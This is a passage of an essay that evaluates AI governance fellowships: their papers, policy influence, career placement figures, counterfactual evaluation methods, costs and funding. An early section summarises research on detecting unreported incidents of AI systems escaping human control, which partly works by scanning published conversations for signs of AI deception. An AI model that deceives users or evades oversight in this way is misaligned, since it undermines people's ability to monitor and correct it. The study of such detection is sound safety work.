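Bollinger and colleagues studied how to detect unreported incidents of AI systems operating outside human control. After a literature review and 14 interviews, they listed twelve kinds of public or partly public evidence that might reveal such incidents, and rated each for feasibility and value. They conclude that detection is "partially feasible and worth building now". They recommend an international monitoring body that is independent of AI companies, with long-term funding from outside the industry and arrangements for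 infrastructure companies to share data.

One of their three priorities is to collect conversations that users have published and look for signs of deception. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the team's adviser Tommy Shaffer Shane works, already does this. It may well be the best method, and he would know its strengths, but an adviser from elsewhere might have pressed the team harder on what it misses, such as behaviour that users don't notice or don't post.

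The team acknowledges that public evidence can't reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the most useful data. The summary presents all three priorities as possible with existing methods and without help from AI companies, but the team rates one kind of evidence behind them as having low feasibility unless regulators provide access.

The frameworks are also untested, since as of June the team knew of no confirmed cases of loss of control. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes, which Richard and colleagues describe as involving cyber capabilities. These failures may offer a first chance to check which of the twelve kinds of evidence would have appeared.

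### What would justify confidence

Richard and colleagues ask how far tests can justify confidence in AI agents that help military commanders. They divide the case for using a system into claims about how it will behave, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. They consider the argument the weak part. For example, an agent might follow orders in all of a hundred test runs. But if it keeps a memory of its work, the agent in use a month later is not quite the one they tested, even though nobody has changed its software.

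The team reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for example, that a system will behave similarly when they repeat a test, that its objectives stay the same, and that they can infer something about the whole from results for its parts. According to the team, AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. If the methods mature, testers can still support narrower claims, such as how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run within a defined mission. Some evidence will come only from use, so the decision to field a system has to be renewed as the evidence ages.

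The conclusion is persuasive for published methods, but armed forces may have better ones that they keep secret, and a review of documents can't rule this out. The team also explains why it expects each assumption to fail but doesn't measure how often it does. A commander would want to know whether a weakened assumption causes an error in one test out of three or one in three thousand.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, deal with confidence in the company. Theirs is the internal audit project that Ulster University joined. The team worked from professional auditing standards, theory and research on AI governance. It separates three levels at which an auditor might work:

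- **Model:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do.
- **System:** whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice.
- **Governance:** whether the board and safety committees can stop a release.

The team rates model audits highest, and governance audits lowest, for cost, delay to releases and how quickly their results go out of date. A major model is released about every 110 days, so an annual model audit would miss two or three releases each year. A model audit also can't show whether someone could steal the model. The team therefore argues for auditing different things at different intervals, and thinks checking systems and governance has broader and more lasting value.

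The team favours having an internal chief auditor work with outside specialists. The internal auditor could see the most sensitive material, while outsiders would make the findings more credible. This seems sensible, although it relies heavily on one employee's independence. The team notes Jonas Schuett's earlier argument that independence could be hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-led company. The ratings of cost and delay are the team's own judgements. The obvious next step would be a trial audit at a single company, which would show whether engineers cooperate and the board reads the report.

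Both papers conclude that assurance expires. They came from different cohorts, but Gomez also gave feedback on the military paper, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

### Advice to governments

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* begins with a criticism of planning for the most likely threat. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but plans for it did not account for COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms. The team proposes asking instead which government powers would help in many different crises.

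It chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. Within each class it varied three features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get a wide spread of scenarios. Raters then judge whether a capability applies to a scenario, whether government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness (E) and its side effects (X) from 1 to 3. A government can then apply whatever decision rule it prefers. The "no-regret" rule, for example, gives each capability this score:

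score = number of scenarios where the capability applies, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 ÷ total number of scenarios

In the small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The team suggests that, if this holds with more raters, a government could act before it settles how much risk it will accept. Similar rankings are to be expected, though, because four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2 and so use largely the same scores. The ranking changes under the stricter fifth rule, which counts only capabilities with an effectiveness of 3. Mobilising institutions falls to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, and containing the deployment of an AI system leads with 0.32, or nine in 28.

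The team recommends that governments decide in advance which institution will lead in each kind of crisis, and check that they have working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps are cheap and would be useful even if every rating in the pilot were wrong.

Good Ancestors' two papers address particular governments. Under one proposal, Pacific Island nations would build on their success in climate diplomacy by voting together on AI safety at the United Nations. They hold 12 of the UN's 193 seats, enough to matter in a close vote. But General Assembly resolutions generally don't bind member states, let alone AI companies, so the votes would mostly influence norms.

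The proposed Australian institute would coordinate research, advise on policy and manage national security risks from AI, and might later help neighbouring countries build expertise. The two proposals conflict slightly. Pacific governments might welcome Australian expertise, but a regional initiative meant partly to project Australian leadership could make it harder for them to form their own position. Good Ancestors says the papers do not necessarily reflect its policy recommendations.

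### How good are the papers?

The Taskforce's papers are preprints, so they may not have been peer reviewed, meaning checked by independent specialists before publication. Sidhu and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference. An outside committee accepted it, though workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does.

A reviewer may catch mistakes that a hurried team misses. Abraham and colleagues say their comparison with California's records covers January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they report results for 85 months. Correcting this probably wouldn't change the main finding, but a reader can't tell whether the dates or the number of months is wrong.

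Open data lets others repeat the work, and the papers differ a good deal here.

| Paper | Main evidence | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Incident reports and California collision records | Both original sources are public |
| Richard and colleagues | 240 testing practices and expert interviews | Dataset on reasonable request |
| *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* | The team's own ratings | Rating criteria and decision rules |
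| Bollinger and colleagues | Literature and 14 interviews | Published literature, but not who the interviewees were |
| Gomez and colleagues | Audit standards and research | The cited sources |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Laws, definitions and research | The cited sources |

Anonymity was a reasonable way to get candid interviews, but it means readers have to trust the team's account of what the experts thought.

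Outside checks are most valuable when they can prove a team wrong. Abraham and colleagues' statistical method did badly when tested against California's collision records, but that test makes theirs the best-tested of these papers. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees corrected parts of the framework, including the idea that the timing of an AI system's activity is a reliable sign. The specialists who checked each jurisdiction in the survey of middle powers could point out a missing law. Feedback from a project's own adviser is a weaker check because the adviser helped to shape the work.

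Citations measure attention from other researchers, and papers a few months old have had little time to collect any. Some early citations also come from inside the programme. The crisis preparedness team, for example, cites the April paper on incident response, whose first author, Gomez, supported the team. Such citations show that the projects build on one another, but not that outsiders find them useful.

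The last test is whether authors say how they used language models, and three of the teams explain this clearly. Richard and colleagues used them to search for literature, organise data into tables and edit prose. The crisis preparedness team used Claude to sort literature and draft text, among other tasks, and also tried having language models produce ratings. Bollinger and colleagues used AI tools to transcribe their interviews and help identify themes.

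A model that misses a minority view among 14 experts could change a finding, which is more serious than an editing error that makes a sentence clumsy. Bollinger and colleagues say that all substantive judgements are their own. This would be easier to trust if two people had coded a few transcripts without AI help and reported how well their themes matched.

### Who has used the research?

A paper's influence on policy can reach four levels: the author publishes it, officials read it, a policy document cites it, and it changes a decision. Each level needs its own evidence, and most papers never change a decision.

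It is easy to confirm that the papers were published. The crisis preparedness paper is the best candidate for one that officials sought out, because Elizabeth Dearden-Williams of the AI Security Institute advised the team, but an adviser's involvement isn't evidence that they did. It remains unverified either way whether any policy document cites the Taskforce's papers or whether any of the papers has changed a decision.

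Checking whether the papers have been used would take fairly little work. Gomez and colleagues wanted to inform guidance on commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risk adequately. A citation in that guidance would put their paper at the third level. If a company then appointed a chief auditor and told a researcher that the paper had prompted the appointment, that would be decent evidence for the fourth. For the other papers, someone could search parliamentary evidence, consultation responses and defence testing policies, then interview the officials who wrote them.

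GovAI reports that AI companies and government bodies increasingly ask its researchers for advice on their policies. This claim is self-reported and concerns GovAI's researchers, not its fellows' papers. Such requests are worth recording for a programme because they show that a decision-maker wanted the answer. Arcadia Impact could publish a yearly count of them without naming anyone.

Press attention is a much worse measure. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal blog post by the AI Incident Database that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". The post spread quickly because its claim was striking, but it had been through none of the checks a study normally receives.

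Even when a government does what a paper recommends, it is hard to tell whether the paper influenced the decision. The Australian government announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, months after the Good Ancestors fellows worked on their proposal for one. But other people had also called for such an institute, and officials may have decided on one without reading the fellows' paper. If AI companies started appointing internal auditors, it would also be hard to tell whether the Taskforce's team had influenced them, since Schuett argued for internal auditors before the team did.

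Suppose a government had a 50% chance of adopting a policy without a paper, and the paper raised this to 52%. If the government then adopts the policy, the chance that the paper made the difference is only 2 in 52, or about 4%. Those two percentage points could still be well worth 384 hours of volunteers' time if the policy matters enough. But nobody could detect an effect that small from one decision, and the paper's authors would be tempted to claim full credit for the decision.

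Officials also use research without citing it. An adviser may repeat one sentence from a paper in a meeting, and a year later nobody remembers where it came from. A minister may also cite a paper to support a decision already made. A citation in a policy document is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for influence.

The three known summer papers date from August, and a few months is too short to judge their influence. The UK government published its 2026 report on national resilience, including its assessment of response capabilities, in July, so the crisis preparedness paper can't have influenced that assessment and could only influence a later one. The internal audit paper has been public since December 2025, so it is a fairer one to check first. If the checks come too late, many more people will have made similar proposals, and it will be harder to trace any influence to these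 papers.

### Papers as training

A paper can arguably succeed even if no official reads it. According to Ulster University, the Taskforce aims to develop participants' knowledge, skills and portfolios by having them produce policy research. On this view, a paper is worth doing well, but the benefit comes from the work participants do later.

This is a good reply to anyone who would close a programme because its first papers had no visible effect, but it needs its own evidence. A finished paper doesn't show how much each associate learned, because the leader and the expert may have fixed the worst mistakes. Arcadia Impact could ask associates to criticise one short policy proposal before the programme and another afterwards, and have someone mark the answers without knowing which were written first.

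Having readers also helps train fellows. Someone who wants to advise governments has to learn what officials can use, and they learn this better from an official's reply than from a colleague's guess. The 14 practitioners who gave interviews and the specialists who checked the survey presumably also hoped to contribute to useful research. A programme that wanted only practice papers could set questions that have already been answered and leave these people's time for projects that someone is waiting to read.

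## What happens to participants' careers

GovAI gives the clearest figure on careers, reporting that about 60% of its former fellows hold a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field, so it defines success more strictly than many programmes do.

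GovAI collected the data itself, presumably for its new database of alumni's careers. Its report doesn't give the number of people the figure covers, the number GovAI couldn't trace, or the definition of a longer-term role, which might include a one-year contract at a think tank. GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, when none of its 81 fellows from 2025 had been out of the program for a full year. The 60% must therefore describe earlier, smaller cohorts, from before GovAI opened its Washington fellowship.

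A part-time programme is unlikely to have the same result. GovAI's fellows work full-time and need new work when the stipend ends, whereas most Taskforce associates presumably still have the job they started with. GovAI also gets over 220 applications per place, so its fellows may have had good prospects anyway. If 20% of Taskforce associates changed career within a year, that could be a better result than GovAI's 60%, provided few of them would have done so without the programme.

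### Figures from other programmes

No placement rate is known for the Taskforce. MATS publishes the most detail. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents said they were working on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The survey got responses from 72 of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programmes (46%), so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

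The definition of success can matter as much as the response rate. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of the scholars who stayed on for a further phase were working full-time on AI safety within five months. That figure seems to combine the 33% who were doing independent research, the 22% who were pursuing a PhD and only 6% who were at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had found no employment.

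MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. If it contacted all 446 fellows counted in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 28% replied. The analysis treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply. Its categories are also hard to interpret because they must overlap almost completely. It places 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab.

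The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American policy jobs, reports the highest rate. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reposts its claim that over 90% of alumni moved to full-time roles in policy and government. An earlier version, in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, uses the phrase "dozens of alumni". Because fellows already work full-time in policy during the fellowship, many may only need to stay in the same kind of job to count toward this rate.

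The Talos Fellowship, another placement programme, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni). The figure comes from a donation appeal quoted in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes. Only two of the 17 publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 fellows, along with their employers, but gives no placement rate. It lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, while her profile on the same page lists Microsoft as her current employer.

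| Programme | Reported outcome | People behind the figure | Time since the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role | Not stated | One year |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% working on alignment | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni | Roughly six months to two years |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time on AI safety | A cohort of 36 | Up to five months |
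| Horizon | Over 90% in full-time policy or government roles | "Dozens" | Not stated |
| Talos | 70% | 83 alumni | Unknown |
| IAPS | Individual destinations, no rate | All 12 fellows from 2024 | A few months |
| ERA | Selected names, no rate | 27 of more than 200 fellows | Varies |
| Taskforce | None known | Unknown | Unknown |

Outsiders can avoid the problem of unanswered surveys by looking alumni up. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including GovAI, IAPS, MATS and Talos but not the Taskforce or FIG. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, though Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition. The sample also leaves out people who never listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to list it.

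Clay's more reliable finding is that 11% of the alumni did another fellowship afterwards. The rate was 10% for GovAI and 20% for ERA. Some people may need six months of training instead of three, but if a programme counts a second fellowship as a successful placement, its placement rate partly reflects its own sector's demand for fellows. Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the alumni worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams, which may or may not be a good outcome depending on what they do there.

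### Twelve fellows after IAPS

IAPS published the next steps of all twelve fellows a few months after its first fellowship ended in October 2024, and five had new posts. Rida Fayyaz, an engineer who had managed projects at Tesla and Apple, went to Microsoft to work on responsible AI, and Vinay Hiremath, a software engineer, accepted a position at GovAI. Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova joined The Future Society after working on its projects as fellows. The organisation had seen three months of their work, which shows more about a candidate than an interview does.

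Four others continued their existing work or studies. Christopher Covino kept his job advising CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and took on a part-time advisory role at IAPS. Ulysse Richard stayed with the UN's disarmament office while finishing his master's thesis. Christian Chung continued his doctorate alongside a fellowship at RAND, and Sumaya Nur Adan continued her research with an AI governance group at Oxford.

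Of the remaining three, Romeo Dean had a job to start when he finished his degree, Tao Burga was working for several organisations, and Jamie Bernardi was planning to look for a role in UK AI policy.

The placement rate for this list depends on who is counted. Five of twelve is 42%, adding Dean and Burga makes it 58%, and including everyone who was working on AI policy or studying it makes it 92%. I would not call any of these dishonest, but a reader who saw only the percentage would draw a very different conclusion from each.

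The strict count also leaves Richard out of the fellowship's placements, although his UN job was on AI in the military. He appears to be the Ulysse Richard who led the Taskforce's paper on military command two years later.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose 60 of 100 fellows enter the field, and so do 40 of 100 equally able applicants whom the programme rejected. The programme can truthfully report a placement rate of 60%, but it has added only 20 people to the field, because the other 40 fellows would have entered it anyway.

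Subtracting the rejected applicants' total from the fellows' total measures the programme's effect only if the two groups are alike. If the rejected applicants were somewhat weaker, and 50 of the 60 fellows who entered the field would have done so without help, the programme added only ten people. The estimate also changes over time. If another 15 of the rejected applicants enter over the next two years and the fellows' total stays at 60, the difference falls to five. The programme would then mostly have helped people enter the field sooner, which is still useful if decisions about AI are urgent.

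Thomas-Walters also points out that even if a fellow would never have got a particular job without the programme, the employer might have hired someone just as good. The programme would then have changed who holds the job without giving the field an extra capable person. Checking this requires asking employers who their second choice was, and none of the 17 programmes in the audit has published anything like this.

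Fellowships outside AI provide good evidence on this. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) studied 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public service programmes. The finalists reached the last stage of selection but didn't become fellows. The researchers compared how each group's employment changed after applying, so that lasting differences between the groups would cancel out. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank but remained eight years after the programme began.

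However, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point, so crediting the programme for every former fellow in government would have greatly overstated its effect.

The 30-point difference can't be applied to AI governance fellowships. Those four programmes put people in government jobs for one or two years, and some agencies could hire them directly afterwards, whereas a Taskforce associate spends 96 hours on a paper. Finalists in the study were also more likely than fellows to work in universities and companies, and some of those jobs would count as successes in AI governance.

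### How a programme could measure its effect

The cheapest way to estimate a programme's effect is to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off. Suppose a programme scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Someone with 71 is probably about as able as someone with 69, but only one of them gets in. Because higher scorers are more likely to enter the field anyway, the evaluator fits a trend line on each side of 70 and measures the gap between the lines at that score. The gap estimates the programme's effect on people near the cut-off.

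Thomas-Walters recommends this design because programmes already have the scores and an evaluator can find most people's later jobs on public profiles. Programmes would still need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis for using their data. They should also define success before anyone looks at the results.

The main problem is that cohorts are small. With 100 fellows and 100 comparable applicants, an observed difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A Taskforce cohort of six teams has 24 associates. Comparing them with 24 applicants would widen the margin to about 28 points, so the same result would be compatible with a large benefit or none at all. Researchers would have to pool data from several cohorts or programmes.

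The Taskforce fills places project by project and may weigh each team's mix of professions, so there may be no single cut-off to study.

Drawing lots would suit the Taskforce better. When two finalists seem equally good for the last place on a team, Arcadia Impact could choose between them at random and follow both people's careers. With six teams in each of three cohorts a year, this would produce up to 18 pairs. Learning much from them would take several years, but the method would cost almost nothing and wouldn't require the Taskforce to accept anyone it considered weaker.

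Ryan Kidd of MATS objects to using a lottery there. In the discussion below the audit, he argues that mentors volunteer their time and will work only with the strongest candidates, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that the field shouldn't accept weaker cohorts when advanced AI may be only a few years away. The first point is a real obstacle at MATS, where mentors choose their own fellows. But none of his points is an argument against looking up past applicants, since that wouldn't change who gets in.

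Kidd also says MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety faster, not to place only those who would never have entered the field otherwise. An evaluator could test whether it does this by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first relevant job.

A member of the ML4Good training programme raises a better objection to the cut-off design, arguing that the top three participants in a group of 15 may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison near the cut-off doesn't measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. The design would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

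Following rejected applicants is complicated because many of them apply again or join a different programme. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants (26%) had applied before. Over a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. If half of the applicants the Taskforce narrowly rejected went to another fellowship, comparing them with its fellows would partly show how the Taskforce differs from other fellowships.

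None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group. ML4Good has since released an impact assessment and says it aims to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. The audit didn't cover GovAI, IAPS, FIG or the Taskforce.

Most programmes instead ask participants what difference the fellowship made. Participants may not know, and those who enjoyed it may overstate its effect. Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were determined enough to enter the field anyway. All Taskforce associates take part without a stipend, but this is weaker evidence of determination because they can keep their salaries.

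### What differs for experienced people

An experienced person may reach a senior post much sooner than a graduate could. One reason, according to John Teichman's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, is that AI safety organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. The piece is based on 23 interviews that MATS held with employers and funders in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some jobs attract hundreds of applicants while organisations struggle to fill relatively senior ones.

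This is encouraging for the Taskforce, but people who are senior in another field aren't always ready to work unsupervised in AI governance. A hospital's head of risk, for example, can run a department without help and still need close supervision when she first assesses an AI company's safety framework.

Other experienced people can use what they learn without changing jobs. Several of IAPS's 2026 fellows are in this position. Ben Carroll leads the UK AI Security Institute's work with national security organisations, and Jack He helped set up Australia's AI safety institute as a government official. Nico Marquardt, a German politician, sits on the supervisory boards of public hospitals and other critical infrastructure. If the fellowship leads Marquardt to ask a hospital better questions about an AI system it plans to buy, that effect would not appear in a list of fellows' new jobs.

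Some people want to move but can't afford the pay cut. A lawyer who earns £90,000 may be able to give the Taskforce 96 unpaid hours but not to live on half her salary for the next ten years.

A placement rate is a poor measure in all three cases. It counts a new head of policy and a new research assistant as one placement each. If it includes only new jobs, it leaves out people who use their knowledge in an existing job, but if it includes everyone in a relevant post, it credits the fellowship with jobs that people already had, like Carroll's. It also puts the lawyer in the same category as someone who lost interest in the second week.

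A programme for experienced people could record each participant's job and responsibilities at the start, then again after one and three years. It should also ask participants which decisions about AI they have worked on and, where possible, have a colleague confirm the answer. This would take more work than checking LinkedIn, but it is manageable for a cohort of 24 associates.

### Do research projects train people for the jobs that exist?

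GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations, communications, management and policy engagement among the roles most in demand, which is why GovAI opened the track. GovAI has itself advertised for a Head of Hiring. This list is one organisation's view of the market rather than a count of vacancies, but GovAI would have little reason to invent a shortage that makes its main fellowship look less useful.

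The supply of junior researchers also seems large. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. Żurek thinks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers are scarcer.

Teichman's interviewees said the main gap among candidates for governance jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Employers valued experience inside a real policy process far more than a separate project completed alone. Only a few of the 23 interviews concerned governance, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what happened to the three IAPS fellows at The Future Society.

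By this standard, a Taskforce project prepares participants unevenly. An associate who has spent 15 years in a ministry doesn't need government experience and may benefit most from learning about AI. An engineer who has never dealt with officials could finish a good chapter and still lack what employers want most. The team leader gets the best training for the jobs on GovAI's list, because they manage a research project and edit other people's work. Associates could get some of this experience by taking turns planning the work or briefing the expert partner.

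A fellowship can also help someone get a job without teaching them much. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Teichman's interviewees highly valued recommendations from people they trust, and wanted mentors to assess fellows in a standard format. A Taskforce leader could easily write such an assessment after twelve weeks. An employer would learn more from it than from an alphabetical list of authors, but would learn little about how well an associate works without supervision.

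New laws may create a different kind of work. GovAI expected its risk management team to spend much of 2026 on how AI companies can comply with requirements from California, New York and the EU, including research on auditing frontier developers. That shows demand for research on the laws, but not that the laws have created openings for former fellows, because companies may give the work to lawyers and compliance staff they already employ or to an outside audit firm. Comparing job advertisements from regulators, AI companies and audit firms before and after each law took effect would give better evidence of new openings.

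If such jobs appear, the associates who worked on internal audit would be obvious candidates. The Taskforce would then have to decide how to count them, because its call excludes corporate AI compliance, which may take up much of an auditor's time at a frontier AI company.

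## What programmes cost, who funds them and what follows for independence

A full-time fellowship costs more than the stipend. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* includes a desk in the London office and help with travel, lunches and visas. GovAI also employs a four-person talent development team and two hiring specialists, who presumably recruit staff as well as fellows. When one of its researchers supervises a fellow, GovAI probably budgets that time as research.

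The Taskforce avoids most of these costs because its associates are unpaid and work from home. It still has to select them, employ staff and pay team leaders. At the rates Arcadia Impact advertised in 2025, a leader who works ten hours a week for twelve weeks would cost £3,600 to £4,800. Leaders for a cohort of six teams would cost £21,600 to £28,800.

### Why GovAI's budget gives no cost per fellow

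GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff costs, including fellows' pay, and about 20% on facilities and equipment. The rest went on contractors, events and travel.

The total works out to about $147,000 for each of the 81 fellows, but it also paid for a research team that grew from 11 people to 17, for 15 year-long Research Scholars, and for fitting out a new London office. Even if every fellow had received GovAI's current Washington stipend of $21,000, stipends would have come to only $1.7 million, or 14% of the total.

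Shared costs are harder to divide. Over a year, 81 fellows who each stay three months need about as much desk space as 20 permanent staff, and GovAI had roughly 35 staff on average. If everyone worked in the office, the fellowship's share of the $2.4 million for facilities would be over a third, or about $11,000 per fellow. That figure is useful for judging whether the fellowship is worth its full cost. It is less useful for deciding whether to run one more cohort, because without the fellowship GovAI would keep paying the same rent until it found a smaller office.

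Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records a grant of £1,876,458 for two research fellowship programmes and a conference, but not the number of fellows. If each programme had 30 to 35 fellows, as ERA plans for winter 2027, the grant would be about £27,000 to £31,000 per fellow. Including the conference makes this too high as an estimate of the cost per fellow, while any money from other funders would make it too low.

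Other grant records give even less detail. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records £1,256,600 for an office, effective altruism groups and AI safety projects. It doesn't mention the Taskforce, which may or may not have received some of this money. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records $441,613 for research and talent development combined, less than 4% of what GovAI spent that year.

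### The cost of one more person in the field

Even an accurate cost per fellow would be the wrong figure for comparing programmes, because some fellows would have entered the field anyway. A funder needs to know what it pays for each additional entrant:

cost per additional entrant = programme cost ÷ (entrants with the programme − entrants without it)

The table compares two imaginary programmes. The part-time programme resembles the Taskforce in size and hours, but all the costs and results are invented.

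| | Part-time, unpaid | Full-time, paid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 30 |
| Programme spending | £72,000 | £900,000 |
| Spending per participant | £3,000 | £30,000 |
| Participants who enter the field | 5 | 18 |
| Those who would have entered anyway | 4 | 9 |
| Additional entrants | 1 | 9 |
| Spending per additional entrant | £72,000 | £100,000 |
| Value of unpaid time | £75,000 | £18,000 |
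| Full cost per additional entrant | £147,000 | £102,000 |

The part-time programme costs a tenth as much per participant as the full-time one, but most of that advantage disappears when cost is measured per additional entrant. When unpaid time is also included, the part-time programme is the more expensive of the two. Its 24 associates give a total of 2,304 hours, valued here at £30 an hour, and six experts give 20 hours each, valued at £50 an hour. The full-time programme's 30 mentors give 12 hours each, also valued at £50 an hour.

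If the part-time programme had two additional entrants instead of one, its full cost per additional entrant would fall to £73,500 and it would again be the cheaper programme. The comparison therefore depends on one person out of 24, and no evaluator could reliably detect a difference that small in a single cohort.

The value of the associates' time is also debatable. A lawyer who gives up her evenings may enjoy the project, while one who turns away clients loses far more than £30 an hour. Their time also produces a paper, so anyone who counts the hours as a cost should count the paper as a benefit. (The full-time fellows' hours don't appear in the table because their stipends already pay for them, at least in part.)

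Experts contribute far fewer hours but are harder to replace. If an official who works on AI security advises a team for 20 hours, she may have 20 fewer hours for her own work on the same risks. A programme that pays its experts nothing has little financial reason to use their time carefully.

### Earlier estimates

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models of several field-building programmes. The models measured benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which weight a year of work by the researcher's role and ability and by the relevance of the topic. They estimated the number of these years with and without each programme, then divided the difference by the programme's cost.

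Their results depended heavily on assumptions. They estimated that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced about 29,000 of these years per million dollars, roughly 170 times the figure for funding a talented scientist directly. They counted one professor as ten research scientists and assumed that a brief event would slightly change many people's research for years. Their estimate for the event was 394,000 before they adjusted for productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research.

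Comparing outcomes with and without a programme also works for governance, but the unit of measurement is unsuitable because it assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. It would probably also assign no value to the work of a fellow who left research to draft regulations.

The models also discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, so a year of work done eight years from now counted for about a sixth of a year of work today. On that assumption, a programme for professionals who can change jobs soon has a large advantage over one for undergraduates. Someone who expects the most useful work to become possible only later would reach the opposite conclusion.

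Arb Research, a consultancy, later assessed AI Safety Camp, where teams work on mostly technical projects. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, or five per project, which is about the Taskforce's team size. Arb's preliminary estimate of the cost of one new AI safety researcher was $12,000 to $30,000. The camp had commissioned the assessment, which relied heavily on what former participants reported. A critic objected that the value of the research matters more than the number of researchers, because a few people probably account for most of the benefit, and this objection applies equally to governance.

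No comparable estimate is known for a governance fellowship. The best recent evidence from a funder is *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues for such programmes in general. Asya, who wrote it, works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She starts from the premise that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem can achieve more than spending the same time on it yourself.

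In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Unprompted, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, at 25%. Only six people named MATS, which was then quite new, and no governance fellowship appears in Asya's list of common influences.

The survey is decent evidence that field-building can change careers, but it provides little information about cost. It left out most of the people the same programmes failed to influence, and some respondents may have hoped for future grants from the team. Asya acknowledges she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work. One person she quotes credits the GovAI fellowship with speeding up a career in AI governance that would probably have happened anyway. A calculation that counts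 only additional entrants would leave out that effect.

### Dependence on a few funders

GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders, along with individual donors who give through two platforms. Asya, whose team is part of Coefficient Giving, lists MATS and BlueDot Impact among the team's biggest grantees. ERA and Arcadia Impact also received money from Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy. Many organisations that train newcomers, publish research and later employ former fellows therefore share a funder.

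A funder can influence research without asking for a particular conclusion. By paying for work on catastrophic risk, it makes research on that risk more common than research on, say, welfare algorithms. Fellows may also avoid criticising an organisation that could later fund or employ them. Catherine, whose career Asya describes, took part in the ERA and GovAI fellowships and then applied to Open Philanthropy. Nothing in her story suggests that anyone influenced her research, but a fellow who hopes to follow the same path has a reason not to criticise Open Philanthropy's grants.

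Relying on the same funder also makes the field fragile. If Coefficient Giving decided that fellowships were a poor investment, several programmes might have to shrink in the same year, including some that another funder would have judged good.

Expert partners create a different problem, since many work for organisations with positions of their own. For example, José Villalobos, the expert on the Taskforce's weak-treaty project, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. His knowledge of treaties is a good reason to choose him, but his employer has an interest in what the project concludes.

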